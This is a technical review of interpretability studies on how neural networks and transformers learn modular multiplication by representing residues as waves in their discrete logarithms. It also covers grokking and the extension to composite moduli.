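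Doshi and colleagues also ran a test without looking at weights, training networks with 5,000 hidden units on twelve polynomials, six modulo 97 and six modulo 23. Half of these, such as (4n₁ + n₂²)³, fit the pattern h(g₁(n₁) + g₂(n₂)) from the paper's conjecture, which also covers multiplication. The other half have an extra term that breaks the pattern, as in (4n₁ + n₂²)³ + n₁n₂.

Training accuracy was 100 percent in all twelve cases. Test accuracy was also 100 percent for the first six polynomials, but below 8 percent for five of the other six. We would expect this from networks that can relabel their inputs and add, but not do much else. The exception is (5n₁³ + 2n₂⁴)² − n₂ modulo 97, where test accuracy reached 72 percent. Guessing would give about 1 percent, so that network learned something general about a task we would have expected it to fail. The paper does not explain what it learned.

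### Circulant features

Mallinar and colleagues studied whole matrices instead of single hidden units, and they included division. Besides networks, they used a kernel machine, which predicts an answer by comparing a new pair with every training pair. Their procedure, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training pairs.
2. Measure which combinations of input positions affect its output most, by averaging products of its gradients.
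3. Rescale the inputs to emphasize those combinations.

The procedure uses no gradient descent. The training error is zero from the first round, but test accuracy stays near zero for about eight rounds and then jumps to 100 percent.

Step 2 produces a feature matrix, and multiplying a network's first-layer weights by their own transpose gives a comparable one. For multiplication and division, both matrices look irregular until their rows and columns are ordered by discrete logarithm. The block that pairs the first input with the second then becomes striped, or circulant.

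In a circulant block, the entry for residues a and b depends only on the difference of their logarithms, and so only on the quotient a/b. Modulo 7, for example, the entries for (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 1), (3, 6), (6, 5) and (5, 3) would all be equal, because a/b is 4 for each pair. If the stripes run along the anti-diagonals instead, the entry depends only on the product ab.

This property is equivalent to being built from waves in the logarithm. Write r and s for the logarithms of the row and column residues, n for p−1, and c(r − s) for the entry. Multiplying the matrix by a wave of frequency k gives

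Σₛ c(r − s) · e^(2πiks/n) = e^(2πikr/n) · Σ_d c(d) · e^(−2πikd/n), with d = r − s.

The second factor on the right is the same for every row, so the matrix returns the same wave multiplied by a constant. This holds for all n waves, which together determine the matrix. A circulant matrix is therefore just a list of n constants, one for each frequency. Conversely, any matrix that only multiplies each wave by a constant is circulant. (With constant anti-diagonals, the matrix also swaps frequencies k and n − k.)

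The stripes appear whether a model uses one frequency or many. For p = 7, a circulant block with the first row 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 contains only one cosine frequency, while a block with a random first row contains all of them. Mallinar and colleagues give a construction that places the residues on a circle and needs only one frequency, but their trained models did not learn it. The learned features had high rank, which suggests many frequencies.

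The stripes also don't show that each hidden unit is a wave. If 60 hidden units had the same arbitrary weights, each shifted one place further in log order than the last, their block would be exactly circulant, but the units need not be single-frequency waves. The IPR measurements of Doshi and colleagues provide that evidence, since they apply to single units.

Mallinar and colleagues report correlations of 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division between the product of first-layer weights and the square root of the gradient-based matrix from step 2, both taken from the same network. These correlations support the idea that the gradient-based matrix describes what a network has learned. They do not measure how well a network agrees with the discrete-logarithm solution, and they are not evidence for it, because reordering the residues moves the entries of both matrices in the same way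 and leaves the correlation unchanged.

They also prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features performs the wave calculation exactly. The proof assumes that the machine trains on the complete table and has a separate feature matrix for each answer. The kernel machines in the experiments trained on only part of the table and used one feature matrix for all answers, so the theorem does not apply to them.

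### Giving the network the logarithms

In the most direct intervention in these studies, Mallinar and colleagues changed the networks' inputs. They generated a random circulant matrix, reordered it by discrete logarithm, and used it to transform the one-hot vectors. They then trained quadratic networks on 17.5 percent of the multiplication table modulo 61, about 650 pairs. With the transformed inputs, the networks reached 100 percent test accuracy within several hundred epochs (passes through the training data), but they had not reached it after 3,000 epochs with ordinary one-hot inputs.

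One-hot vectors contain no information about logarithms, but after the transformation, the vector for each nonzero residue is the vector for 1 with its entries shifted by that residue's logarithm. The transformation in effect gives the network the table of logarithms, so the network only has to learn to add. The circulant matrix was random, so it did not need to favor any particular frequencies.

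The experiment therefore shows that log order makes multiplication much easier to learn. It doesn't show that a network with ordinary inputs finds log order by itself; the evidence for that is still the stripes. The comparison lacks a control that uses a random circulant matrix in integer order, so it can't rule out that some of the benefit comes from replacing sparse inputs with dense ones.

### The transformer modulo 113

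Nguyen's short paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gives the most detailed measurements. His transformer has four attention heads and 512 hidden units. It memorized its training pairs by about epoch 500, and the test loss fell between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen continued training to epoch 40,000, and test accuracy reached 100 percent.

| Measure | Integer order | Log order |
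|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a unit's strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The last two rows are the most impressive. The average of 92.5 percent is close to the roughly 96 percent that a perfect ReLU unit would reach. The embedding is also compact, with an effective rank that Nguyen reports as 10.3 out of a possible 112, without giving a formula. The four frequencies alone would need seven dimensions.

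He describes the computation in four steps. His measurements cover the first step well, the third partly, and the second and fourth not at all.

| Step | What Nguyen measured | What he inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The embedding represents each residue by waves in its logarithm | Four peaks in the log-order spectrum, and wave-like principal components | That each of the 128 dimensions carries a single frequency |
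| 2. Attention moves both inputs to the position of the equals sign | Nothing | That the waves arrive there intact |
| 3. The hidden units form waves in the sum of the logarithms | One frequency in 496 units, and diagonal stripes in heatmaps of unit activity | That the units together produce the cosine and sine of the sum |
| 4. The output layer compares these waves with each candidate's logarithm | Nothing beyond the accuracy | The cosine formula for the logits |

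The inference in step 1 is stronger than it needs to be, because even a clean solution can mix several frequencies in one dimension.

The architecture guarantees that something like step 2 happens, because the network makes its prediction at the equals sign and only attention can bring information there from other positions. Besides moving the waves, attention could already do part of the work that Nguyen assigns to the hidden units, because it multiplies numbers that depend on the inputs.

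The 85 percent test in step 3 cannot distinguish a wave in the sum of the logarithms from a wave in their difference, because both have the same frequency along each axis of the grid. Only the stripes distinguish them, and Nguyen gives examples of these but no count. Nanda and colleagues made the missing measurement for addition. They measured the activity of the hidden units along the directions for each main frequency, and a single cosine or sine of the sum explained close to 100 percent of its variance.

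The closest measurement for step 4 comes from Chen and colleagues, who fitted the logits of a transformer that multiplies modulo 165, a composite number. For the 80 residues that have an inverse, character scores at the main frequencies explained 71.2 percent of the variance, compared with the 95 percent that Nanda and colleagues reached for addition. Chen and colleagues suggest that nonlinear scaling, distorted waves or small corrections for particular classes might explain the shortfall.

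### Two ways to combine the waves

Nguyen writes in the conference listing that his results demonstrate a "Discrete-Log Clock." The name refers to the Clock, an algorithm for addition in which the network multiplies waves to add their angles, like turning the hands of a clock. But he acknowledges that networks can also add by a different algorithm, the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues found in 2023.

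The Pizza algorithm also starts with points on a circle, but it adds them instead of multiplying them. The sum lies at the angle halfway between theirs, or directly opposite, and doubling either angle gives the angle of the answer. The sum gets shorter as the two points get farther apart, and is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle, so the correct logit is high for some pairs and low for others.

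A transformer could use either algorithm with discrete logarithms, and most of Nguyen's measurements would look the same. Both algorithms need waves in the embedding, and a hidden unit that only adds two waves and applies ReLU also passes the 85 percent test. The heatmaps favor the Clock because they show stripes, while such a unit would produce a lattice of spots.

In tests on synthetic data, *Grokking Can Be Steered* found that the waves of the Clock explained 81 percent of the variance of a Pizza, and the Pizza's components explained 81 percent of a Clock's. A fit of 71 percent, like that of Chen and colleagues, therefore does not show which algorithm the network uses either.

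A better test for addition is to hold the difference between the inputs fixed and measure how much the correct logit still varies, as a share of its total variation. The share is high for the Clock, whose correct logit does not depend on the difference. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a Clock and 0.17 for a Pizza, and counted networks below 0.6 as Pizzas. For multiplication, the test would hold the quotient a/b fixed. It requires only the trained network's logits, but Nguyen does not report it.

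### Other seeds and other networks

Nguyen mentions his experiments on ten primes only in his conclusion and gives no data for them. He does not say which ten of the fourteen primes from 59 to 113 he used. He also retrained the network modulo 113 from different random initial weights. About 80 percent of these runs showed the mechanism, with Gini coefficients from 0.45 to 0.61.

Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, which is hard to reconcile with one exception in five. The exceptions could be networks that had not generalized by the end of training, had too much noise in their spectra, or multiplied in some other way. Only the last kind would count against the discrete-logarithm account. Nguyen does not say which kind he saw or how many seeds he used. With five seeds, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 30 to over 99 percent.

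Chen and colleagues come closest to an independent replication, using the same architecture as Nguyen and similar training settings. Over ten seeds modulo 113, 7 to 13 dimensions (9.6 on average) were needed to account for 95 percent of the embedding's variance. That is enough for roughly three to seven frequencies, in line with Nguyen's four to seven. The log-order spectra they show for selected seeds peak at different frequencies in different runs.

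This makes it less likely that Nguyen's main network was a lucky case. But it does not explain his exceptions, because a small number of dimensions is not by itself evidence of logarithms. And if one seed in five behaved differently on average, a set of ten seeds would contain no exceptions about 11 percent of the time.

Xu used a different architecture and measured how strongly the network's internal state responds to small steps along the main directions of training. For multiplication, the responses for the three leading directions all peaked at frequency 29 in log order. For the first direction, this frequency had 32 percent of the power, while the peak in integer order had 5.4 percent. A flat spectrum would have about 2 percent at each frequency.

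The remaining 68 percent of the power was at other frequencies, so this result is much less clean than Nguyen's. Similarly, in a regression, waves in the logarithm explained 11 to 26 percent of the variance in the responses, while ordinary waves explained 2 percent. Xu trained networks from three seeds but shows the spectra for only one. His measure is a squared length, so the peak at 29 need not be a frequency in the weights. Two waves whose frequencies differ by 29 could also produce it.

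### Whether the networks use the waves

None of the five studies includes a frequency ablation for multiplication, but weight decay provides an indirect argument that the waves matter. With Nguyen's settings, it shrinks every weight by 0.1 percent per epoch. Between epochs 14,000 and 40,000, a component with no effect on the training loss would shrink to less than a hundred-billionth of its size. The optimizer can maintain a weak background because it scales up small gradients, but four dominant peaks probably could not survive unless the network used them. This argument doesn't show how the network uses them, and it would apply equally to a Clock and a Pizza.

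There is direct evidence for addition. Nanda and colleagues removed the main frequencies from each of their networks, and performance fell below chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds a control with random frequencies. It ranks the frequencies by their strength in the first-layer weights, keeps or removes the strongest ones, and then does the same with equally many frequencies drawn at random, averaging over 20 draws for each network. This control tests whether removing any few frequencies would do the same damage.

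Running the same experiment for multiplication should not be hard. Nguyen, Mallinar and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues have all published their code, and their networks are small enough to retrain with little compute.

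## Why training arrives at this solution

These networks learn weights that are waves in the discrete logarithm, without being given a table of logarithms. This happens because multiplying nonzero residues modulo p is, for a network with one-hot inputs, the same problem as adding modulo p−1, and gradient descent on addition tends to turn each hidden unit into a single wave.

### Multiplication as addition under other names

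The first part is a symmetry argument with four premises:

1. Inputs and answers are one-hot, so the network has separate weights for each residue and no information about their order.
2. The initial weights are independent random draws from the same distribution for every residue.
3. The optimizer applies the same rule to every residue's weights.
4. The training pairs are a random sample of the table.

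We can copy a network that is about to learn multiplication modulo 7, without zero, and in each of the copy's weight lists move the weight for residue x to position log₃ x. If we rename the training examples in the same way, 6 × 6 = 1 modulo 7 becomes 3 + 3 = 0 modulo 6. On every renamed example, the copy computes exactly what the original network computes on the original example. The two networks therefore have the same loss, and each weight keeps its gradient when it moves. So after every training step, the copy is still the original network with its weights moved.

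Adam preserves this match because it scales each weight's steps by that weight's own past gradients, which move along with the weight. Weight decay shrinks all weights in the same proportion, so it preserves the match too.

The copy is learning addition modulo 6. By premises 2 and 4, its starting weights and training pairs are as likely to be drawn as they would be in an experiment on addition itself. Training times, accuracies and weight shapes therefore have the same probability distribution in both tasks, as long as we order the multiplication weights by discrete logarithm.

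Power and colleagues made this point informally in 2022. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved it in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) for two-layer quadratic networks with independent random initial weights. Their theorem allows the first input, the second input and the answer to each be renamed differently, and an appendix extends it to Adam. They conclude that a permuted version of the addition table is exactly as hard to learn as the original. Because their result allows any modulus, it also covers multiplication modulo 113 without zero, which is a permuted version of addition modulo 112.

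Renaming the two inputs separately also covers subtraction and division. If we rename b as −b in only the second input, addition modulo p−1 becomes subtraction. For a two-layer network with separate input weights, multiplying or dividing nonzero residues modulo p is therefore the same problem as adding or subtracting modulo p−1. A transformer usually has one embedding for both inputs, so both must be renamed the same way. Multiplication can still become addition, but division can only become subtraction.

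The network learns the position of each residue separately, from the training pairs that contain it, and has no procedure for computing logarithms. In Nguyen's experiment modulo 113, each residue appeared as the first input in about 34 training pairs. If the training data omitted a residue, the network would have no way to work out its logarithm from those of the other residues.

### Where the premises fail

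Zero is the mildest exception. When the data include zero, the renamed task is addition modulo p−1 with one extra symbol, and adding anything to that symbol gives the same symbol. Results about plain addition therefore don't carry over exactly, but pairs with a zero are a small part of the table, and they stay the same however the other residues are ordered.

The first premise fails when numbers are written in digits. Because 12 and 13 share the digit 1, a training step on one also changes how the network processes the other. When the numbers modulo 113 are ordered by their discrete logarithm to base 3, 12 is followed by 36, which shares no digit with it. Renaming the ten digits cannot turn multiplication into addition.

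The second premise, that the residues start out alike, does not hold with pretrained embeddings. In an extreme case tested by Furuta and colleagues, networks given a frozen embedding from an addition network failed to learn multiplication.

The fourth premise depends on how the experimenter splits the table. Mallinar and colleagues drew their training pairs at random, as is usual. The premise would not hold if the network trained on small factors and was tested on large ones, because ordering the factors by logarithm does not keep the small ones together.

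An optimizer can also break the symmetry if its penalty depends on the order of the residues. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani penalize the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients of the embedding and output layers. This favors a few strong frequencies, and they report that it bypasses grokking and makes training up to three times faster. For multiplication, the penalty helps only if the transform takes the residues in order of their discrete logarithms. In integer order, the penalty is about as large for a perfect logarithmic wave as for random weights of the same overall size.

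Dalal and colleagues also trained models on several operations at once. Models trained on addition and subtraction used the same frequencies for both. When the operations were addition and multiplication, the two sets of waves became entangled in the same embedding dimensions, which made targeted interventions harder. This result doesn't follow from the relabelling argument, because no single renaming turns both tasks into plain addition. Addition needs the numbers in their usual order, with period p, while multiplication needs them ordered by discrete logarithm, with period p−1.

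One embedding can still hold both kinds of wave. A logarithmic wave is spread thinly over the ordinary frequencies, so subtracting waves of one kind should mainly affect one operation, while deleting whole embedding dimensions would damage both. Dalal and colleagues instead separated the two spectra during training by applying their penalty to groups of dimensions.

### Why each hidden unit ends up with one frequency

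The symmetry argument shows that multiplication and addition have the same kind of solution, but it doesn't explain why that solution consists of waves. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* comes closest to explaining this. It proves that, for every finite group, training almost surely drives each hidden unit to one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. A finite group is a finite set with an operation that can always be undone, such as addition modulo n or multiplication of nonzero residues modulo p. For multiplication modulo p, the theorem means that each hidden unit ends up with one frequency in the logarithm.

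The proof applies to a quadratic network early in training on the complete table, when its logits are still close to zero. All candidate answers then have nearly equal probability, and the loss is approximately a sum of separate terms, one per hidden unit, so each unit can be studied alone.

Expanding the square for one hidden unit gives the squares of its two input weights and twice their product. The squares have no effect on this approximate loss. For a fixed a, the product ab runs through every nonzero residue once as b varies, so the square of a's weight raises all answers equally on average. Only the product of the two input weights remains. Up to a constant factor, and leaving aside a different factor for the quadratic character, training increases

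E = Σₖ αₖβₖγₖ cos(φₖ + ψₖ − ωₖ).

Here αₖ, βₖ and γₖ are the amplitudes of frequency k in the first input list, the second input list and the output list, and φₖ, ψₖ and ωₖ are the corresponding phases. The sum leaves out frequency 0. Each list has a fixed Euclidean norm, so the squares of its amplitudes add up to a constant, which we can set to 1.

The cosine is largest when the output phase is the sum of the input phases, as it is in the exact weights. Concentrating the energy in one frequency also raises E. If the phases meet this condition and m frequencies share the energy equally, each amplitude is 1/√m and E is m · (1/√m)³ = 1/√m. This is 1 for one frequency, 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four.

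An equal split is a point of balance, but an unstable one. When the phases are aligned and the three amplitudes at each frequency match, the ratio of two amplitudes changes according to

d/dt ln(α₁/α₂) = α₁ − α₂,

in suitable units of time. The stronger frequency pulls ahead, and the larger its lead, the faster the lead grows. The full proof shows that training from a random start avoids all such balanced states with probability one.

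Each single frequency is a stable end point of training, so the starting weights determine which one a hidden unit learns. In their earlier paper on addition, He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism: the unit learns the frequency with the best combination of high initial amplitude and small phase error. Different units start with different weights, so the network learns a range of frequencies.

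The theorem's conditions are some way from the usual experiments.

| | Theorem | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Complete table | 30 to 50 percent of the pairs |
| Hidden units | Squaring | Squaring or ReLU |
| Logits | Close to zero | Grow during training |
| Weight lists | Fixed length | Free, often with weight decay |
| Optimizer | Continuous gradient flow | Adam or AdamW in discrete steps |

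The theory also doesn't establish where training on the true loss ends up. The theorem describes the limit of training on the approximate loss, and the paper's bound on the difference between the two grows exponentially with time. The bound is useful for any fixed period if the logits start small enough, but it doesn't cover the limit.

A second training stage freezes the waves and increases only their scale. The loss then falls to zero if the right answer already has the highest logit for every pair. The paper proves this condition only for commutative groups without a nontrivial self-conjugate representation, which is a non-constant wave equal to its own complex conjugate. Multiplication modulo an odd prime always has such a wave, the quadratic character, so the proof of perfect accuracy does not cover it, although the theorem about individual hidden units does.

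In 2024, researchers still disagreed somewhat about what ordinary training finds. Gromov had reported that both plain gradient descent and AdamW arrive at his periodic weights for addition. Mohamadi and colleagues wrote in a footnote that this did not match their experience, but gave no details. The later theorem supports Gromov on the shape of individual hidden units, at least for the complete table.

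### When a times −a ties with a²

The excluded case matters because of a tie. For a network that uses the same input weights for a and b, the paper derives a closed formula for the logits:

logit(c) ∝ 2 · [c = ab] + [c = a²] + [c = b²] + constant,

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The secondary peaks at a² and b² are harmless if they are in different places. But a² and b² coincide when b = −a, and their combined height then equals that of the right answer.

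| Inputs modulo 7 | Right answer | a² | b² | Highest logits, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 for candidate 6 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 for candidate 2 |
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 for candidate 5 and 2 for candidate 2 |

This cannot happen in addition modulo an odd number, because there 2a = 2b only if a = b. Section 5 of the paper, which derives the formula, avoids the problem by excluding self-conjugate representations, which also excludes every commutative group of even size.

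The secondary peaks come from two of the nine waves in a hidden unit's output, cos(2X − Z) and cos(2Y − Z), which have phases φ − ψ and ψ − φ. If the two inputs have independent phases, these waves cancel over many hidden units and the secondary peaks disappear. If the inputs share their weights, φ equals ψ, and both waves remain at half the height of the wanted wave.

The paper is inconsistent here. Section 3 uses separate input weights and reports that their phases are independent, but it gives the formula with secondary peaks, which, according to the expansion, should apply only to shared weights.

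Appendix F.2 covers a group of even size but does not mention the tie. The group has 30 elements and, after renaming them, is the nonzero residues modulo 31 under multiplication. Most hidden units still learn an ordinary frequency with a free phase, but those that learn the quadratic character have only a sign in place of the phase. The network has separate input lists, so the tie should not arise when the phases are independent.

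With shared input weights, the tie between a² and −a² on the input pair (a, −a) doesn't depend on the closed formula. A wave of odd frequency has opposite values at a and −a, so a hidden unit that adds them receives 0. Only units with even frequencies respond to the pair, and their output weights are the same for c and −c. The right answer, −a², therefore gets the same logit as a², whatever the amplitudes. This applies to ReLU as well as squaring, as long as each hidden unit has the same single frequency in all its weight lists.

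Such a network would be unreliable on p−1 pairs, about 1 percent of the nonzero table for p = 97. It could break the tie if some hidden units mixed frequencies.

The same pairs could help identify the algorithm in a transformer. Nguyen's network uses one embedding for both inputs, and 112 of its 12,544 pairs have the form (a, −a). About 78 of these were probably in the test set, where accuracy was 100 percent, so something in the network must break the tie. Attention could break it by giving the two inputs different weights. The Pizza algorithm, which adds two points on a circle with equal weight, should perform especially poorly on these pairs, because a and −a are exactly opposite at every odd frequency. An easy test would be to compare the network's margin on these pairs with its margin on others.

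### Why memorization comes first

The theorem does not explain grokking. It assumes that the network trains on the whole table, leaving no held-out pairs for it to generalize to late in training. The paper lists the case of separate training and test data as an open problem.

Mohamadi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the relabelling symmetry. Early in training, a wide network behaves approximately like a kernel machine that compares examples by a fixed rule, set by the network's initial weights. This rule contains no information about which of the many relabelled addition tables is correct. A fixed kernel would therefore have to do well on all of them at once, and Mohamadi and colleagues prove that this requires training on a constant fraction of the table. With less data, the kernel's expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The network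 can still fit its training pairs in this phase, so it memorizes them.

Later in training, the hidden units change enough that the network leaves the kernel phase. Networks that fit the training data with a nearly optimal margin relative to their largest weight need only slightly more than p^(5/3) training pairs to generalize, up to a constant factor. As p grows, this is a shrinking fraction of all p² pairs.

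Their experiments on addition fit this account. The comparison rule hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then it changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights reduced the delay and could remove it, although training became slower. The kernel machines of Mallinar and colleagues also fit this account, because they generalized only after several rounds of adjusting their kernel to the data.

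But the lower bound is on squared error, and a model with large squared error can still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a corresponding bound holds for accuracy.

He et al. describe three stages in learning addition: memorization, followed by two phases of generalization in which weight decay removes the rest of the memorized solution and sharpens the waves. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because Gromov observed it with plain gradient descent and no regularization. The two findings are compatible if weight decay is one of several ways to push a network out of its early solution. By the relabelling argument, whatever explains grokking for addition modulo p−1 also explains it for multiplication of nonzero residues modulo p.

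### Which other tasks networks should learn

The weak version of the conjecture in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* predicts that two-layer networks reach 100 percent test accuracy on tasks of the form h(g₁(n₁) + g₂(n₂)) modulo p. The strong version extends this prediction to transformers and other standard networks that have not been pretrained. Neither version specifies how much training data is necessary.

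The paper defines all three functions on the residues modulo p. If the inner sum is also taken modulo p, the paper's example of multiplying by adding logarithms fails, and no other choice of functions gives multiplication for any prime above 3.

Counting pairs of nonzero inputs proves this. For a fixed nonzero b, different values of a give different products, so g₁ must take p−1 different values on the nonzero residues. The same is true of g₂, so each function misses exactly one residue. One value of the inner sum then comes from p−1 pairs, and each of the others comes from p−2 pairs. But every nonzero product must come from exactly p−1 pairs. The function h can merge groups of pairs but cannot split them, so at most one product can come from the right number of pairs. For p = 7, the groups have sizes 6, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, but each of the six nonzero products needs 6 pairs.

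Leaving the inner sum unreduced would fix the example but make the conjecture far too broad. With g₁(a) = a and g₂(b) = pb, every pair (a, b) has a different sum, so h could produce any table, including a random one. The natural fix is to take the inner sum modulo p−1 for multiplication and modulo p for the polynomials that contain addition, although multiplication still fits only if zero is excluded.

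The relabelling argument supports the repaired conjecture when g₁, g₂ and h are invertible. The task is then addition with the inputs and answers renamed, so a two-layer network with separate input weights must learn it as easily as addition. However, none of the six polynomials of this form that networks learned in the experiments is a renamed addition table, because each contains an even power, which gives x and −x the same value. Networks can evidently also learn tasks that merge some inputs or answers, which neither the symmetry argument nor the theorem about groups explains.

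## Why a composite modulus breaks the method, and what replaces it

When the modulus is composite, multiplying different inputs by the same nonzero number can give the same result. Modulo 15, for example, 3 times 4, 3 times 9 and 3 times 14 all give 12. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives exact weights for multiplication only for a prime modulus. Those weights don't carry over to a composite modulus because some nonzero residues have no discrete logarithm, and the others may not all be powers of the same number.

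### Zero divisors

A zero divisor is a nonzero residue that gives 0 when multiplied by some nonzero residue. Modulo 15, both 3 and 5 are zero divisors, because 3 · 5 = 15 ≡ 0. A prime modulus has no zero divisors.

Zero divisors cannot have logarithms. For example, 3 · 5 and 3 · 10 are both 0 modulo 15, so log 3 + log 5 would have to equal log 3 + log 10, which would give the different residues 5 and 10 the same logarithm.

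Relabelling the inputs and the answers separately doesn't help either. Every row of an addition table contains each answer exactly once, but in the multiplication table modulo 15, the row for 3 contains only 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, three times each.

The residues that have an inverse are called units, and they are exactly those that share no factor with the modulus. Modulo 15 there are eight: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. A product of units is again a unit, so one could leave out all other residues, as Nguyen left out zero. This removes only a few pairs for a prime, but it can remove most of the table for a composite modulus. Only 64 of the 225 pairs modulo 15, or 28 percent, consist of two units, and modulo 165 the share is 24 percent.

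### Units without a generator

Even the units may lack a primitive root. Modulo 8, the units are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and their squares are 1, 9, 25 and 49, which all leave a remainder of 1. Each unit therefore has at most two distinct powers, too few to produce all four units.

The eight units modulo 15 have the same problem. If x is a unit, x² is 1 modulo 3 and x⁴ is 1 modulo 5, so x⁴ is 1 modulo 15, and no unit has more than four different powers. The powers of 2, for example, are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the other four units are their negatives, 14, 13, 11 and 7. We therefore need two exponents, u and v, to write a unit as x = (−1)^u · 2^v.

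Gauss proved that a single generator produces all the units modulo n if and only if n is 1, 2, 4, q^k or 2q^k, where q is an odd prime and k is at least 1. Exactly half of the numbers from 1 to 100 are on this list.

Most other moduli fail for the same reason as 15. Suppose n is a product of two numbers r and s that are both greater than 2 and have no common factor. The number of units modulo r and the number modulo s are both even, so the powers of any unit modulo n return to 1 after at most half as many steps as there are units. The only other moduli that fail are the powers of 2 from 8 upward. For these, Vaughan (2023) uses two exponents in *Math 571 Chapter 2 Multiplicative Structures*, writing every unit modulo 2^k as (−1)^u · 5^v, where u is 0 or 1 and v runs from 0 to 2^(k−2) − 1.

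A missing generator is the smaller of the two problems. The appendix of *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) notes that every finite commutative group splits into cyclic parts, so one can train a separate network for each part and combine the networks into a larger one. The theorem that training leads each hidden neuron to a single representation also covers every finite group, including the group of units modulo any n. But neither result covers zero divisors, which have no inverses and so don't belong to the group of units.

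The modulus 9 shows that the two failures are independent. Its units have a generator, 2, whose powers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 7 and 5. But no power of 2 is divisible by 3, so the residues 3 and 6 still have no logarithm. They are zero divisors, because 3 · 6 = 18 ≡ 0 modulo 9.

### One logarithm per prime

If no prime divides the modulus more than once, the Chinese remainder theorem solves both problems. For n = 15, each combination of a remainder modulo 3 and a remainder modulo 5 corresponds to exactly one residue. Here are the 15 residues arranged by these remainders, with the nonzero remainders in order of their discrete logs to base 2, which is a primitive root modulo both primes.

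| | 0 mod 5 | 1 mod 5 | 2 mod 5 | 4 mod 5 | 3 mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 mod 3** | 0 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| **1 mod 3** | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| **2 mod 3** | 5 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

To multiply two residues modulo 15, we multiply their remainders modulo 3 and, separately, their remainders modulo 5. For example, 7 has remainders (1, 2) and 12 has remainders (0, 2). Their product has remainders (0, 4), which are the remainders of 9. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 7 · 12 = 84 = 9 modulo 15.

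Each of these smaller multiplications has a prime modulus, so the earlier methods apply. Nonzero remainders have logarithms, and zero needs separate treatment, as before. For example, 12 has no logarithm modulo 15, but its remainder modulo 5 is 2, which has one, and its remainder modulo 3 is 0.

The residues fall into four classes according to which of their remainders are zero. Chen and colleagues define the same classes by each residue's greatest common divisor with the modulus.

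| Class | Residues | Identity | Pairs that give each residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Divisible by 3 but not 5 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 | 20 |
| Divisible by 5 but not 3 | 5, 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Divisible by both | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Each class is a group with its own identity. In the second class the identity is 6, since 6 · 3 = 18 = 3, 6 · 9 = 54 = 9 and 6 · 12 = 72 = 12. Neither 3 nor 12 has an inverse modulo 15, but they are inverses within this class because 3 · 12 = 36 = 6. All four residues are 0 modulo 3, so under multiplication the class behaves exactly like the nonzero residues modulo 5.

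The identities also explain products between classes. To compute 4 · 3, we first multiply 4 by 6, which gives 24 = 9. This sets the remainder modulo 3 to zero and keeps the remainder modulo 5. The factors 9 and 3 are now in the same class, and 9 · 3 = 27 = 12, the same as 4 · 3.

### Adding a score for each prime

The simplest network built on this idea gives each candidate one point for every prime at which it matches the product:

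logit(c) = [ab ≡ c modulo 3] + [ab ≡ c modulo 5].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For 7 · 12, candidate 9 gets 2 points. Candidates 0, 3, 6 and 12 match only modulo 3, and candidates 4 and 14 match only modulo 5, so each of these gets 1 point. All the others get 0. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no wrong candidate can match modulo every prime.

The weights for this network, and the further networks and proofs below, are derivations that do not rest on a published source.

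For a prime q, let χₖ(x) be the wave of frequency k in the logarithm of x modulo q, with the value 0 if x is a multiple of q. The frequencies run from 0 to q−2. If c is not a multiple of q, then

[x ≡ c modulo q] = (1/(q−1)) Σₖ χₖ(x) · χₖ(c)*,

where the star stands for the complex conjugate. This is the familiar average of waves, which is 1 if they are all in phase and 0 otherwise. If c is a multiple of q, the test is

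[x ≡ 0 modulo q] = 1 − χ₀(x),

because χ₀ is 1 everywhere except at the multiples of q. To apply the tests to x = ab, the network uses the rule χₖ(ab) = χₖ(a)χₖ(b), which also holds when a factor is a multiple of q, since both sides are then 0.

It remains to multiply χₖ(a) by χₖ(b) with squares. For two real numbers, two hidden units are enough:

uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)².

A complex wave and its conjugate together need six hidden units, which use the six evenly spaced phase pairs from the example 4 × 5 modulo 7. The unwanted terms still cancel exactly, even when one input is a multiple of q. The constant 1 needs one more hidden unit, with a weight of ½ for every residue in both input lists.

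For n = 15, this takes 15 hidden units: one for the constant, eight for the four real waves, and six for the one complex pair. For n = 165 = 3 · 5 · 11, it takes 43. The network makes no mistakes, but its margin is limited. With three primes, the right answer gets 3 points and the closest wrong answers get 2.

### Characters on all residues

To give every wrong candidate a logit of 0, the network has to multiply the prime tests instead of adding them. This requires functions that combine waves for different primes.

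A character on all residues is a function F, not identically 0, that satisfies F(ab) = F(a)F(b) for all residues a and b, including zero and the zero divisors. Algebraists call these functions semicharacters. Hewitt and Zuckerman constructed them in *The Multiplicative Semigroup of Integers Modulo m* (1960).

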